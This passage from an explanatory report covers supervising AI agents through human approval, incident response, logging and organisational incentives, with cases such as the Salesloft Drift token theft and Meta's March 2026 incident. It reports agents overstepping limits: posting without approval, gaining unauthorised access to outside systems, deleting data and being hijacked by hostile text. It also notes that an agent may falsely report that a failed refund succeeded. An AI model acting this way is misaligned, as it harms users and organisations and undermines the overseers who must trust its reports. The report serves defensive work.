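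People with relevant skills still miss many defects in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent on short tasks. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and the participants knew that those checks were incomplete. They fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

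A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The numbers are small, but the gap remained after adjusting for task difficulty. An agent that is usually right may therefore be harder to supervise than one that fails often.

Asking users to approve fewer actions does not guarantee that they will block more of the harmful ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an assistant that proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight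 harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the user. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began and blocked actions at a rate about 20 percentage points lower than participants who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because a user may welcome an unrequested call to confirm a flight. The sessions were too short to produce much fatigue. Yan recruited part of the third group separately, which weakens the comparison.

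### The work of approving 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each agent takes 50 actions a day, and a person needs 20 seconds to check an action. Checking all 10,000 actions would take about 56 hours a day, which is full-time work for seven people. If only 5% of actions need approval, the 500 checks would take less than three hours.

The saving comes from leaving 9,500 of the day's 10,000 actions unreviewed, so human approval can't stop any harmful ones among them. If 20 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and the company's rules send 16 of those to a person, the number stopped is 16 multiplied by the share that the approver catches.

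| | Check everything | Check 5% | Check 5% more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 10,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total time | 55.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 16.7 hours |
| Harmful actions an approver sees | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Share caught (assumed) | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 1 | 0.8 | 8 |

The table's 5% catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, and its 50% rate is slightly below that of Yan's participants, who answered 10 to 18 requests each. Neither figure comes from a company's own approvers, so the table shows only how the quantities interact. One person who answers 500 requests a day is likely to be as inattentive as seven people who answer 10,000 between them, so sending fewer actions for approval saves money but doesn't by itself stop more harm. To stop more, the company has to spend some of the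 saved time on slower checks, spread over several people. Even then, 12 harmful actions get through, because the rules miss four and people approve eight.

The average rate of requests also doesn't show how long agents wait for approval. Over an eight-hour day, 500 requests average about one a minute, which one person can handle at 20 seconds per request. But if a fault makes 60 agents ask at once, the last waits 20 minutes. An agent that asks at midnight may wait until morning.

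Dayos, an automation company in IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of tickets, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, such as production deployments. Dayos treats the automated tickets as fully reversible, but if an impostor gets a password reset and reads data from the account, resetting the password again does not undo the exposure.

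### Testing the approvers

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that a company has to test for effectiveness, like any other. IMDA suggests tracking how often approvers reject or change an action, how quickly they answer, and which approvers differ sharply from their colleagues.

The override rate, the share of an agent's requests that a human approver rejects, is easy to collect but doesn't by itself show whether the approver is catching bad requests. Suppose 1% of requests are bad. A careful approver who rejects 90% of the bad requests and 0.1% of the good ones has an override rate of about 1%. A careless approver who rejects 1% of all requests at random has about the same rate but stops only 1% of the bad ones. A sudden fall in the rate deserves investigation, though it may only mean that a new model makes fewer mistakes.

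Very short response times are a better warning that someone answered a request without reading it properly, since nobody can read 60 words in two seconds. Longer response times are weaker evidence of care. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

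Planted cases measure the catch rate directly. The payment service can insert a fake refund request that resembles a real one, record the clerk's answer and then discard the request, so that a wrong approval pays out no money. If a clerk catches 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 60 caught out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Somebody outside the clerks' team should write the cases and include subtle ones, because a test made up of absurd requests will overstate the catch rate.

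The results may also help approvers improve. After participants in the Python study saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain part of the increase.

Companies can also make refusal easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. If a clerk can approve with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse, the form favours approval. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for both approvals and refusals.

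### When approval is infrastructure

A permission dialog in a coding tool is usually a product feature. The person who answers it is often the one who wants the task finished, and can often turn the dialog off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how risky it is to turn prompts off. Even if an administrator locks the setting, the dialog does not cover actions that reach the target service by another route.

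Approval becomes infrastructure when someone independent gives it and the target service enforces it. At the retailer, the payment service would hold any refund above $200 until a clerk approved it through the clerk's own account. The agent's token could create a request but not approve one, and the agent team could not change the rule. Banks' maker-checker procedure and two-person review of software releases work this way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions. A company can build approval on these by issuing a credential for one action only after the approver agrees.

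This arrangement guarantees that a second person answered, but not that they paid attention. If the clerk catches half of the fraudulent claims, the retailer still pays the other half, so the clerk has a refund limit too. The clerk must also be allowed to take time over each claim. If a manager counts refunds handled per hour, the clerk will approve them quickly, however well the payment service enforces the approval step.

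Approval suits actions that are rare, high-stakes and hard to reverse, and that the approver understands. For mistakes that a service can undo, a recovery period often protects customers better than approval does. Railway's recovery period, for example, gives a customer 48 hours to notice an error that an approver might have had 20 seconds to spot.

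## Responding when an agent causes an incident

Some harmful actions get past even a careful approver, and the company then has to limit the damage. It follows the same steps as after any software failure or break-in, but the work at each step is different when an agent caused the incident.

| Step | Ordinary incident | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Errors, outages or strange logins raise an alarm | The harmful call may succeed without an error, under a valid token |
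| Identify the kind of cause | Engineers reproduce the fault | The agent may not repeat the action when they try |
| Stop | Engineers switch off a program or block an account | Copies, sub-agents and scheduled jobs may keep running |
| Revoke | Someone resets a password | Tokens may sit in several services, some of them held by vendors |
| Find what it touched | The program's functions limit the search | The agent chose its own route, perhaps across many systems |
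| Restore | Engineers reload the last good version or backup | Right and wrong changes are mixed, and the agent's memory may need cleaning |
| Notify | The company tells affected customers | It must also tell people who relied on what the agent told them |
| Review | Reviewers look for a bug, an intruder or a slip | They also have to separate the model's behaviour from the access it had |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to handle agents within their existing security procedures, and to develop and test ways to detect a compromised agent, contain it and recover. They leave the details to each company.

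### Noticing the incident and identifying its kind

Monitoring software often looks for departures from normal behaviour, which works less well for agents because their normal behaviour varies so much. Systems that the agent does not control provide better signals. At the retailer, these include a jump in refunds rejected at the cap, a token used from an unfamiliar network address, and a mismatch between what the agent told a customer and what the payment service recorded. The agencies also recommend prioritising cases where a guardrail blocked an action or an approver refused one.

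Even AI developers can miss an incident for a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

An agent can also do more harm while people discuss the alert. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer at the hearing technology company Starkey, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The agencies therefore recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The retailer's payment service could cut the agent's refund limit to zero whenever refunds reach three times their usual hourly total, and the agent could still look up orders.

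With the immediate loss contained, responders can work out what kind of incident they have. Four explanations are common:

- **Mistake.** The agent's own record contains the call, nobody tried to mislead it, and it needed the permission for its job.
- **Misconfiguration.** The agent had access that nobody meant to give it, or someone had changed its prompt, tools or settings.
- **Hijack.** An email, web page or stored memory contained instructions that the agent followed.
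- **Stolen token.** The target service recorded a call that the agent never made.

The causes of agent incidents overlap, since a hijacked agent usually does the most harm when someone has also misconfigured its access. Responders should treat their first diagnosis as provisional and revoke the agent's access without waiting for a better one.

Investigators can test for a hijack by replaying the task many times in staging, with and without the suspicious text. If the agent issues the bad refund in 14 of 20 runs with a customer's attachment and in none of 20 without it, the attachment is very likely the cause. But 20 runs without a bad refund on their own would be compatible with a mistake rate of up to about 14%.

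### Why stopping the agent is not enough

When an engineer stops an agent's process, that copy stops working, but the hosting platform may restart it within seconds. Stopping the process can also leave other things in place.

The agent's access token works until it expires or the service rejects it. Many agents also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login, so revoking only the current access token may stop the agent only briefly. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so they may accept a revoked token until it expires.

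A scheduled job may run under the hosting service's identity instead of the agent's. If the agent set up a nightly task to edit customer records, the task will still run that night after the agent has stopped. Requests already in a queue may also go through. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, may have their own processes and tokens. The agencies warn that operators cannot always see these sub-agents, and recommend recording who delegated authority to whom, with an expiry time on each delegation.

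At the retailer, a workable order is:

1. Block the agent's identity at the payment service and other target services.
2. Revoke its access and refresh tokens, and those of its sub-agents.
3. Save its memory and recent inputs, then stop every copy and disable automatic restarts.
4. Cancel its scheduled jobs and queued requests.
5. Try a harmless call with each old token and confirm that the service refuses it.

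Blocking the agent first limits the loss even if engineers take an hour to find all its copies. Blocking it may leave work half-finished, so responders also need a list of unfinished operations.

How fast the revocation takes effect can matter more than how fast someone notices the problem. If the payment service lets the agents pay out at most r dollars an hour, the loss cannot exceed

r × (time to detect + time to decide + time for revocation to take effect).

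Suppose an incident can cause losses of up to $30,000 an hour, and responders take 20 minutes to detect it and ten more to decide how to respond. If the service then rejects the agents' tokens immediately, the loss is at most $15,000. If responders only stop the agents, and a thief has a copied token that is valid for another hour, the loss could reach $45,000.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

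In August 2025, attackers stole data using a chat agent's access, but not the agent itself. The agent, Drift, is a product of the sales software company Salesloft and lets visitors chat on a company's website. Many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held tokens for those connections. The attackers used the tokens to read the records of more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media.

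Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the fullest account from a victim. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains the vendor's notices and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account. The following timeline draws on all three sources.

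| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Start of the intrusion, as Mandiant later dated it |
| 12 August | The attacker first logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
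| 25 August | Cloudflare disables its Drift account and removes Salesloft's software |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Drift returns |

No single party could cut off all of the access. Salesloft could invalidate the tokens it managed centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys, which are long-lived credentials, had to revoke each key themselves inside each application. Salesforce and Google could block Drift from their own services, and both did. Cloudflare could have disabled its Drift account at any time, but it had no reason to suspect the account until three days after Salesloft had acted.

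Cloudflare had evidence of the attack in its logs. The attacker spent four and a half days counting records and checking limits before taking the data, and logged in from network addresses outside those Salesloft publishes for Drift's traffic. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from the published addresses would probably have blocked those logins, and Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions.

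Revoking the stolen tokens was only part of the work, because the stolen records also contained credentials that customers had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare built tools to search the text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

As part of its first response, Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This would have created new tokens on a platform that the attacker had broken into, and according to Mandiant the intrusion lasted until 5 September. Nothing published shows that anyone stole the replacement tokens, but a company should normally secure the place where it keeps tokens before it issues new ones.

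Salesloft later strengthened logins for privileged users, shortened sessions, reduced privileges and improved its logging. It also stopped using personal access tokens for its code repositories on GitHub. Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, reconnected them with new credentials and began replacing those credentials weekly. That September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into its GitHub account or why it stored the tokens where it did. Mandiant's published summary includes neither explanation.

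### What a log must hold

Cloudflare could reconstruct the theft because other logs survived after the attacker deleted the export job. When an agent causes an incident, investigators need enough detail to trace each action from the request to its effect. For a single refund, the retailer's log might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's message, and the version of the agent and its prompt | Whether anyone asked for the action |
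| Data read | The order record and an attached letter | Whether false or hostile text could have misled the agent |
| Tool call | Refund $180 on order 4417, at 21:14:06 | Exactly what the agent requested |
| Identity used | Refund agent, copy 12, acting for customer 883, with the token's reference number | Who authorised it and which token to revoke |
| Approval | The clerk, what the clerk saw and the answer, or "none required" | Whether the approval step worked |
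| Result | The payment service's confirmation and the amount paid | What somebody has to reverse |

Every log entry for a task needs the same task number in every system, and a sub-agent's entries also need the number of the agent that started it. Otherwise the retailer may have complete logs from five systems and no way to join them. The result of a refund should come from the payment service, because the agent may report that a failed refund succeeded. The log should contain a reference to the access token rather than the token itself, so that anyone who steals the log doesn't also get working credentials.

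The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. They also warn that agents' long chains of reasoning produce huge, repetitive logs. A company can keep the six fields for every action and discard the reasoning text sooner. The fields need to be kept for a long time. Salesloft, for example, discovered the Drift intrusion about five months after it began, so a 90-day log would have gone back only to late May.

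When an agent works under a person's identity, even a complete log cannot show which of them acted. If an operator denies deleting an environment, for example, the cloud provider's log cannot show whether the request came from the operator, the agent or someone using stolen credentials. Investigators also cannot list the agent's other actions that day. The quickest way to revoke the agent's access is to lock out the operator, who may be the person best able to repair the damage.

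The Drift victims were better placed to investigate because Drift connected to Salesforce as a separate user. Larsen and colleagues could therefore tell companies to review everything that user had done. The chatbot and the thief used the same credential, so companies needed the network address and the name of the connecting software to tell them apart.

### Meta's incident of March 2026

An agent can also cause harm through someone else's account, and investigators may then be unable to find the damage by tracing the agent's own tool calls. This happened at Meta in March 2026.

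A Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report. The answer was inaccurate, and an employee followed it. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that this gave unauthorised staff access to systems holding sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level.

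Different people could have stopped this at different points. Whoever ran the agent tool could have required approval before it posted. The engineer could perhaps have deleted the answer before anyone used it. Once the employee had acted on the answer, stopping the agent or revoking its tokens would not have helped, and only someone able to reverse the change could have restricted access to the data again.

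Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. It also said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. How reliable that statement is depends on whether Meta logged every read of the exposed data during those two hours, including reads by employees with ordinary-looking accounts. Meta has not published the incident report, so outsiders cannot check this or see what the company changed afterwards. Most of the public detail comes from one article in The Information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* lists a single news report, which relays that article.

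To investigate an incident like this one, a company has to trace the agent's advice as well as its actions. If an agent's forum post has a reference number, and engineers cite that number when they change a system, investigators can find everyone else who followed the advice.

### Restoring: the deleted television edit

If the retailer's agent changed 400 customer records correctly and 30 wrongly, restoring last night's backup would also erase the 400 correct changes. Engineers can instead use the log to reverse only the wrong changes, starting with the latest, and to check whether a person has edited any of those records since. The agent should restart with a clean memory and without the email or web page that misled it, or the same incident may recur within minutes.

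When an agent or a person deletes something outright, the company needs a working backup. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November.

On 14 October, the newspaper Aftonbladet cited sources who said that the production company, Mastiff, had let an AI agent into the server and that the agent had deleted the season. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reported that TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI. On 19 October, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 had investigated and found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake, with no AI involved. Programme director Mia Lindqvist blamed a failed backup.

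TV4's finding is the better evidence because it comes from a named executive after an investigation, while Aftonbladet's sources were anonymous. The coverage does not include the server log that would settle the matter. The agent story has persisted anyway, and *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) retells it as fact under a subheading that gives TV4's explanation.

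On either account, whoever controlled access to the server could have prevented the deletion. Once the edit was deleted, only the backup could have saved it. The raw footage survived, so editors are recutting the season, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. Örn estimates that many hundreds of days of work were lost. The reports describe the recut but no change to the server's access rules or backups.

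The case resembles that of PocketOS, which got its data back only because its cloud provider had another copy. In both cases, people learned during the emergency that the backup they had counted on was missing or out of reach. A company can find this out earlier by regularly restoring a backup to an empty system and opening the files, since a message that the backup "completed" does not show that anyone can use it.

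### Whom to notify, and when

A company rarely knows the full extent of an incident when it sends its first notice. Salesloft at first told customers that the problem affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google found that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. By then, customers who had relied on the first notice had lost eight days. A company can avoid this by stating in its notice which connections it has checked and which it has not.

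A deployer should begin its own response without waiting to hear from its vendor. The software company Elastic received no notification about Drift but began investigating after the public disclosure. It found that its Salesforce data was safe and that one email account had been exposed. To do the same, a company needs to know which vendors hold tokens to its systems, so its agent register should include agents that vendors run.

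When an agent causes an incident, the company may need to notify people it would not notify after a data breach. If a retailer's agent promised refunds that the policy forbids, those customers need a correction even though nobody took their data. The owners of every system the agent could reach also need to know, because they may hold the only log of what it did there. Laws and contracts may set deadlines for these notices.

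### Classifying the cause

It is easy to blame an incident on "user error" because someone usually did something unwise shortly before the damage. According to Briefly's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, a Meta spokesperson stressed that the agent had made no technical changes and that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot. Even if both points are true, they don't explain why one employee's change could expose sensitive data for two hours. Amazon's "user error" explanation for the Kiro outage raised a similar question about the operator's role.

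The label "AI error" can hide just as much about an incident's causes. If PocketOS had blamed only the model, it could have switched to another and left the same token in the same file.

A post-incident review can avoid both labels by answering these questions separately:

1. Which action did the damage, and who or what took it?
2. What information and instructions led to it?
3. Which permission or missing check let one error have that effect?
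4. Why did detection and recovery take as long as they did?
5. Who will fix each of these, and by when?

The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for tracing incidents to causes across the whole system. Investigators examine the controls that should have prevented the loss and ask why each was inadequate. They also ask why the people involved thought their decisions made sense at the time.

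One way to test whether a review is complete is to imagine a more careful person, or a better model, in the same position. If the next mistake could still cause the same loss, the review is unfinished. Citing "human error" does not complete the review of the television case, because the backup would also have failed after any later deletion. The review of Meta's case is also incomplete, since wrong advice can come from a colleague or an old manual too.

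Reviewers who trace everything to "the system" may excuse a person who knowingly switched off a safeguard or overlook a real defect in the model. Replaying the incident can help them detect such a defect. If a new model version makes the bad refund in 14 of 20 runs and the old version makes it in one, "AI error" is a well-supported finding, and the vendor needs to know about it. Reviewers should record both that finding and the refund limit's failure to contain the error.

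### Who may switch off an agent that earns money

The person who benefits most from an agent is badly placed to decide whether to stop it. Suppose the retailer also runs a sales agent that earns $20,000 in profit an hour, and an alert suggests that someone has hijacked it to hand out discounts. If the alert is right, another hour will cost $120,000. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × $120,000 > $20,000,

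where p is the chance that the alert is right. The threshold is one in six. The on-call engineer should therefore stop the agent while the alert is still more likely to be false than true, and most such stops will look unnecessary afterwards. A sales manager with a monthly target will tend to wait for proof.

The retailer should set out in writing, before any incident, who can stop an agent and who can restart it. The on-call security engineer can stop any agent alone, at any hour, and managers should not penalise a false alarm made in good faith. Restarting should involve more people. The security team confirms that the old tokens no longer work, the technical owner confirms which version will run, and the sponsor accepts the remaining risk. A partial stop is often less disruptive. Without the power to grant discounts, for example, the sales agent could still answer questions and take orders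 at full price.

The Drift case shows that companies involved with the same product can respond to an incident very differently. Salesforce, which did not depend on Salesloft's sales, disconnected all of Salesloft's products in late August as a precaution, though Salesloft said it had seen no malicious activity outside Drift. Salesloft's customers could no longer exchange data between the two systems or use Salesloft's forecasting tools properly. Mandiant later found only limited reconnaissance in the main Salesloft application, so the wider disconnection probably prevented little theft, though nobody knew that at the time. Salesloft took Drift offline 16 days after detecting the problem and kept it offline for 11 days.

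The retailer can test its incident response by rehearsing it. It can plant a hostile message in staging at an inconvenient hour and record how long the team takes to notice it, decide what to do, and make every token stop working. The exercise should include a sub-agent and a scheduled job that the responders haven't been told about, and the sponsor should be unreachable. The team should also restore a backup and reconstruct one refund from the logs without asking the agent.

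The retailer should also test how the business runs without the agents. They handle 600 refund requests an hour. If a clerk needs five minutes for each, replacing the agents takes 50 clerks, and the retailer almost certainly does not have that many on a Saturday night. It needs a reduced service it can switch on at once, such as accepting requests and promising an answer within three days. Without one, the engineer on call will hesitate to stop the agents, even if the written policy allows it.

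## Why teams treat agents as features

The controls that would have prevented the deletions at PocketOS and Replit are old and fairly cheap. Companies sometimes lack such controls because nobody has noticed the gap. Other times the team knows about the gap but leaves it open because the control would cost the team more than it would save them.

### A control that pays for the company but not for the team

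Suppose a team can spend $50,000 a year to give its agent a separate account with narrow permissions and keep that account under review. This control reduces the agent's chance of causing a $5 million loss from 4% a year to 1%. The expected annual loss falls by $150,000, from $200,000 to $50,000, so the company comes out $100,000 ahead each year after paying for the control.

If the team itself bears only 10% of any loss, through its budget and the time it spends on repairs, the control saves it an average of $15,000 a year but costs it $50,000. Other departments, shareholders and customers bear the rest. Skipping the control therefore leaves the team $35,000 a year better off on average and lets it launch sooner.

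A team that looks only at its own costs will install a control when

s × (p₀ − p₁) × L > c.

Here s is the team's share of the loss, p₀ and p₁ are the yearly chances of the loss without and with the control, L is the size of the loss, and c is what the team pays. With these numbers, s has to be more than one third. The company can raise s, lower c or make the control a condition of launching.

| Arrangement | Team pays | Team saves | Does the team install the control? |
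|---|---|---|---|
| Team bears 10% of losses | $50,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Company charges 40% of losses to the team | $50,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Twenty teams share one control that costs $200,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | Yes |
| Security can veto the launch | $50,000 | $15,000, and it may launch | Yes, if launching is worth over $35,000 a year to it |

Charging losses back to a team works only if the team can pay. A team with an annual budget of $1 million can pay at most $1 million of a $5 million loss, so the control saves it only $30,000 a year on average, and it still says no. The finance department could instead charge the team for the risk, at $200,000 a year for an agent without the control and $50,000 for one with it. Adding the control would then reduce the team's charge by $150,000 every year, whether or not anything went wrong. But somebody has to estimate the annual chance of a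 loss, here 4% without the control and 1% with it, and a company has few past losses of this size to base those estimates on.

A veto also creates a bias. A security chief who is blamed for losses but gets no credit for launches might insist on the same control even if it cost $400,000 a year, which would leave the company $250,000 worse off.

Incentives also don't explain every missing control. PocketOS's founder bore much of the damage himself, yet the company left a powerful token in a readable file because it did not realise what the token could do. No system of charges would have prompted it to secure the token.

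### Counting use and counting avoided harm

A company can count how many people used an AI tool today, but not the losses that its safety controls prevented. Suppose twenty teams each install the $50,000 control, at a total cost of $1 million, and their risks are independent. The expected number of incidents falls from 0.8 to 0.2 a year. But the company would have a 44% chance of a year with no incidents even without the controls, and it still has an 18% chance of at least one with them. After one year, a finance director could easily conclude that the money had achieved nothing.

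Managers have a reason to measure use. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argues that most people will not try a new way of working without an incentive (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). But he worries that if employees expect to succeed by using more of a resource, they will simply use more of it. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

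### Amazon's adoption metrics

Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of its coding agent, Kiro, and tracked adoption closely. An internal leaderboard called Kirorank also scored staff on their activity in Kiro. Some employees ran agents on unnecessary tasks to raise their rank, a practice known as tokenmaxxing, after the tokens, or units of text, that vendors use to measure and bill for a model's work. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had said that usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed their managers watched it anyway.

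Amazon shut the leaderboard down in spring 2026 and said it had never been a formal or approved tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who announced "controlled friction" after the March outages, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The public complaints were mostly about wasted computing. Pointless runs are also a safety risk if the agent has real permissions, because each run is another chance to make a mistake.

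In October Amazon published a revised role guideline for its software engineers, with an explanatory memo. In that memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls measures such as text-token usage, tool adoption and the number of code changes "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. If managers turn them into targets, costs and complexity will grow. Amazon keeps them because long-term outcomes arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, and because it finds that the measures "correlate well with the outputs that matter".

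The memo expresses more concern about people who use AI little. It attributes the correlation partly to teams that have embraced AI and partly to teams and individuals who have not and "are falling behind" (quoted in Tilo (2026), *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). It advises managers to look at teams around the 10th percentile of adoption to learn why they are not using AI effectively, and at teams around the 90th to check that heavy use brings matching gains in delivery. It also tells engineers that if current tools don't help their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and that they should document the reasons and take them to their manager. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes this passage in full. The memo says engineers may use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers, but Tilo notes that it leaves open whether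 formal reviews and promotions use them.

The adviser Mark Neely sums up the difficulty in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (2026): "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." An engineer who restricts an agent for safety faces the same problem, because the agent does less and the team's usage falls. Managers see the reason only if they ask for it, which the memo tells them to do.

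The correlation between adoption and delivery is weak support for judging teams by these metrics. Strong teams may adopt new tools first, and the correlation doesn't account for losses in other departments. However, no public evidence connects the 80% target with Amazon's outages. Amazon has also adopted a measure, normalised deployments, which tracks whether engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but it still records only benefits.

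Other companies have had similar trouble. At Meta, an employee's leaderboard ranked roughly 85,000 workers, who used more than 60 trillion text tokens in 30 days. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that executives were complaining about costs by July 2026. Companies noticed the waste within months because vendors sent them bills. One argument for the internal risk charge is that companies get no such bill when they skip a control.

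### Responsible for safety, but unable to stop a launch

Employees want agents with broad access, and security teams want narrow permissions. Amazon partly addresses this by holding the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, calling this "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, and the logs record whom it acted for. This makes the person who deploys the agent bear more of the consequences, though no employee can repay $5 million, and it does not give security staff a say before the launch.

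NASA's two space shuttle accidents are among the best-documented examples of safety staff who lacked that say. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of Challenger and later worked on the staff of the board that investigated the 2003 loss of Columbia. In *System Effects*, she writes that NASA's safety organisation depended on the agency for its funding and authority, and that NASA cut safety staff even as it flew more often. The Challenger commission called for an independent safety office with its own funds and direct authority over every safety body in the agency. NASA created the office but left each space centre with a safety organisation that reported to the centre's director and got its money from the activities it oversaw. The Columbia investigators found that a single office still controlled cost, schedule and safety.

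A company repeats this arrangement when the engineer who reviews an agent reports to the head of the product, or when product groups pay for the security team by the project. The reviewer can object, but must raise the objection with the people who set the budget.

A second weakness was how NASA's officials got their information. Before each launch the agency held a Flight Readiness Review, a formal, adversarial, four-tier process open to all. These reviews never halted flights over the faults that later destroyed the two shuttles, because senior officials relied on the project groups for engineering analysis and each review built on the last. The safety staff could not run their own tests. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the organisation's structure obscured how serious the problems were even though nobody hid them.

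A security reviewer who sees only the agent team's test results and description of the permissions is in much the same position, even with a veto. To use the veto well, the reviewer needs to read the token's actual scope and the agent's logs, and needs time and money for independent tests.

### What vendors sell

Vendors that charge for use earn more when their customers' agents do more work, and an agent that keeps stopping for permission does less. If the agent destroys a database, the vendor suffers some embarrassment but the customer bears most of the loss, so the vendor's share s in the model is small. The vendor therefore has good reason to advertise autonomy, and to advertise guardrails as what makes it safe. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway promoted its guardrails with the phrase "Guardrails fix that". Cursor warns in its documentation that its own guardrails are best-effort,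 but a team choosing a product may well see only the advertising.

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, security researcher Johann Rehberger complains that vendors offer agents to the public while warning that those agents may compromise the user's system. He considers it especially dangerous when a vendor makes the insecure choice by default, because the customer then takes the risk without deciding to.

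Publicity can change a vendor's priorities quickly. Railway added its 48-hour delay only after the PocketOS case became public, though its staff already knew about the gap. Replit began separating its databases within days of Jason Lemkin's posts. Customers without an audience have less influence, so it is more useful for them to ask for finer scopes and safer defaults before signing.

### How each shortcut makes the next one seem safe

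Vaughan's explanation of the shuttle accidents is the best-known account of how careful organisations come to accept danger, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. Rubber seals called O-rings in the shuttle's booster rockets had shown erosion for years before a failed seal destroyed Challenger. Foam had struck the shuttle on many flights before one piece fatally damaged Columbia. Engineers examined both problems repeatedly and judged the damage acceptable each time, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement.

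The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest had become routine, and repeated damage looked like proof that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes one example, in which engineers sealed the joints with heat-resistant putty, the shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to view the O-rings as an acceptable risk. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but the schedule left no time to study ambiguous ones thoroughly.

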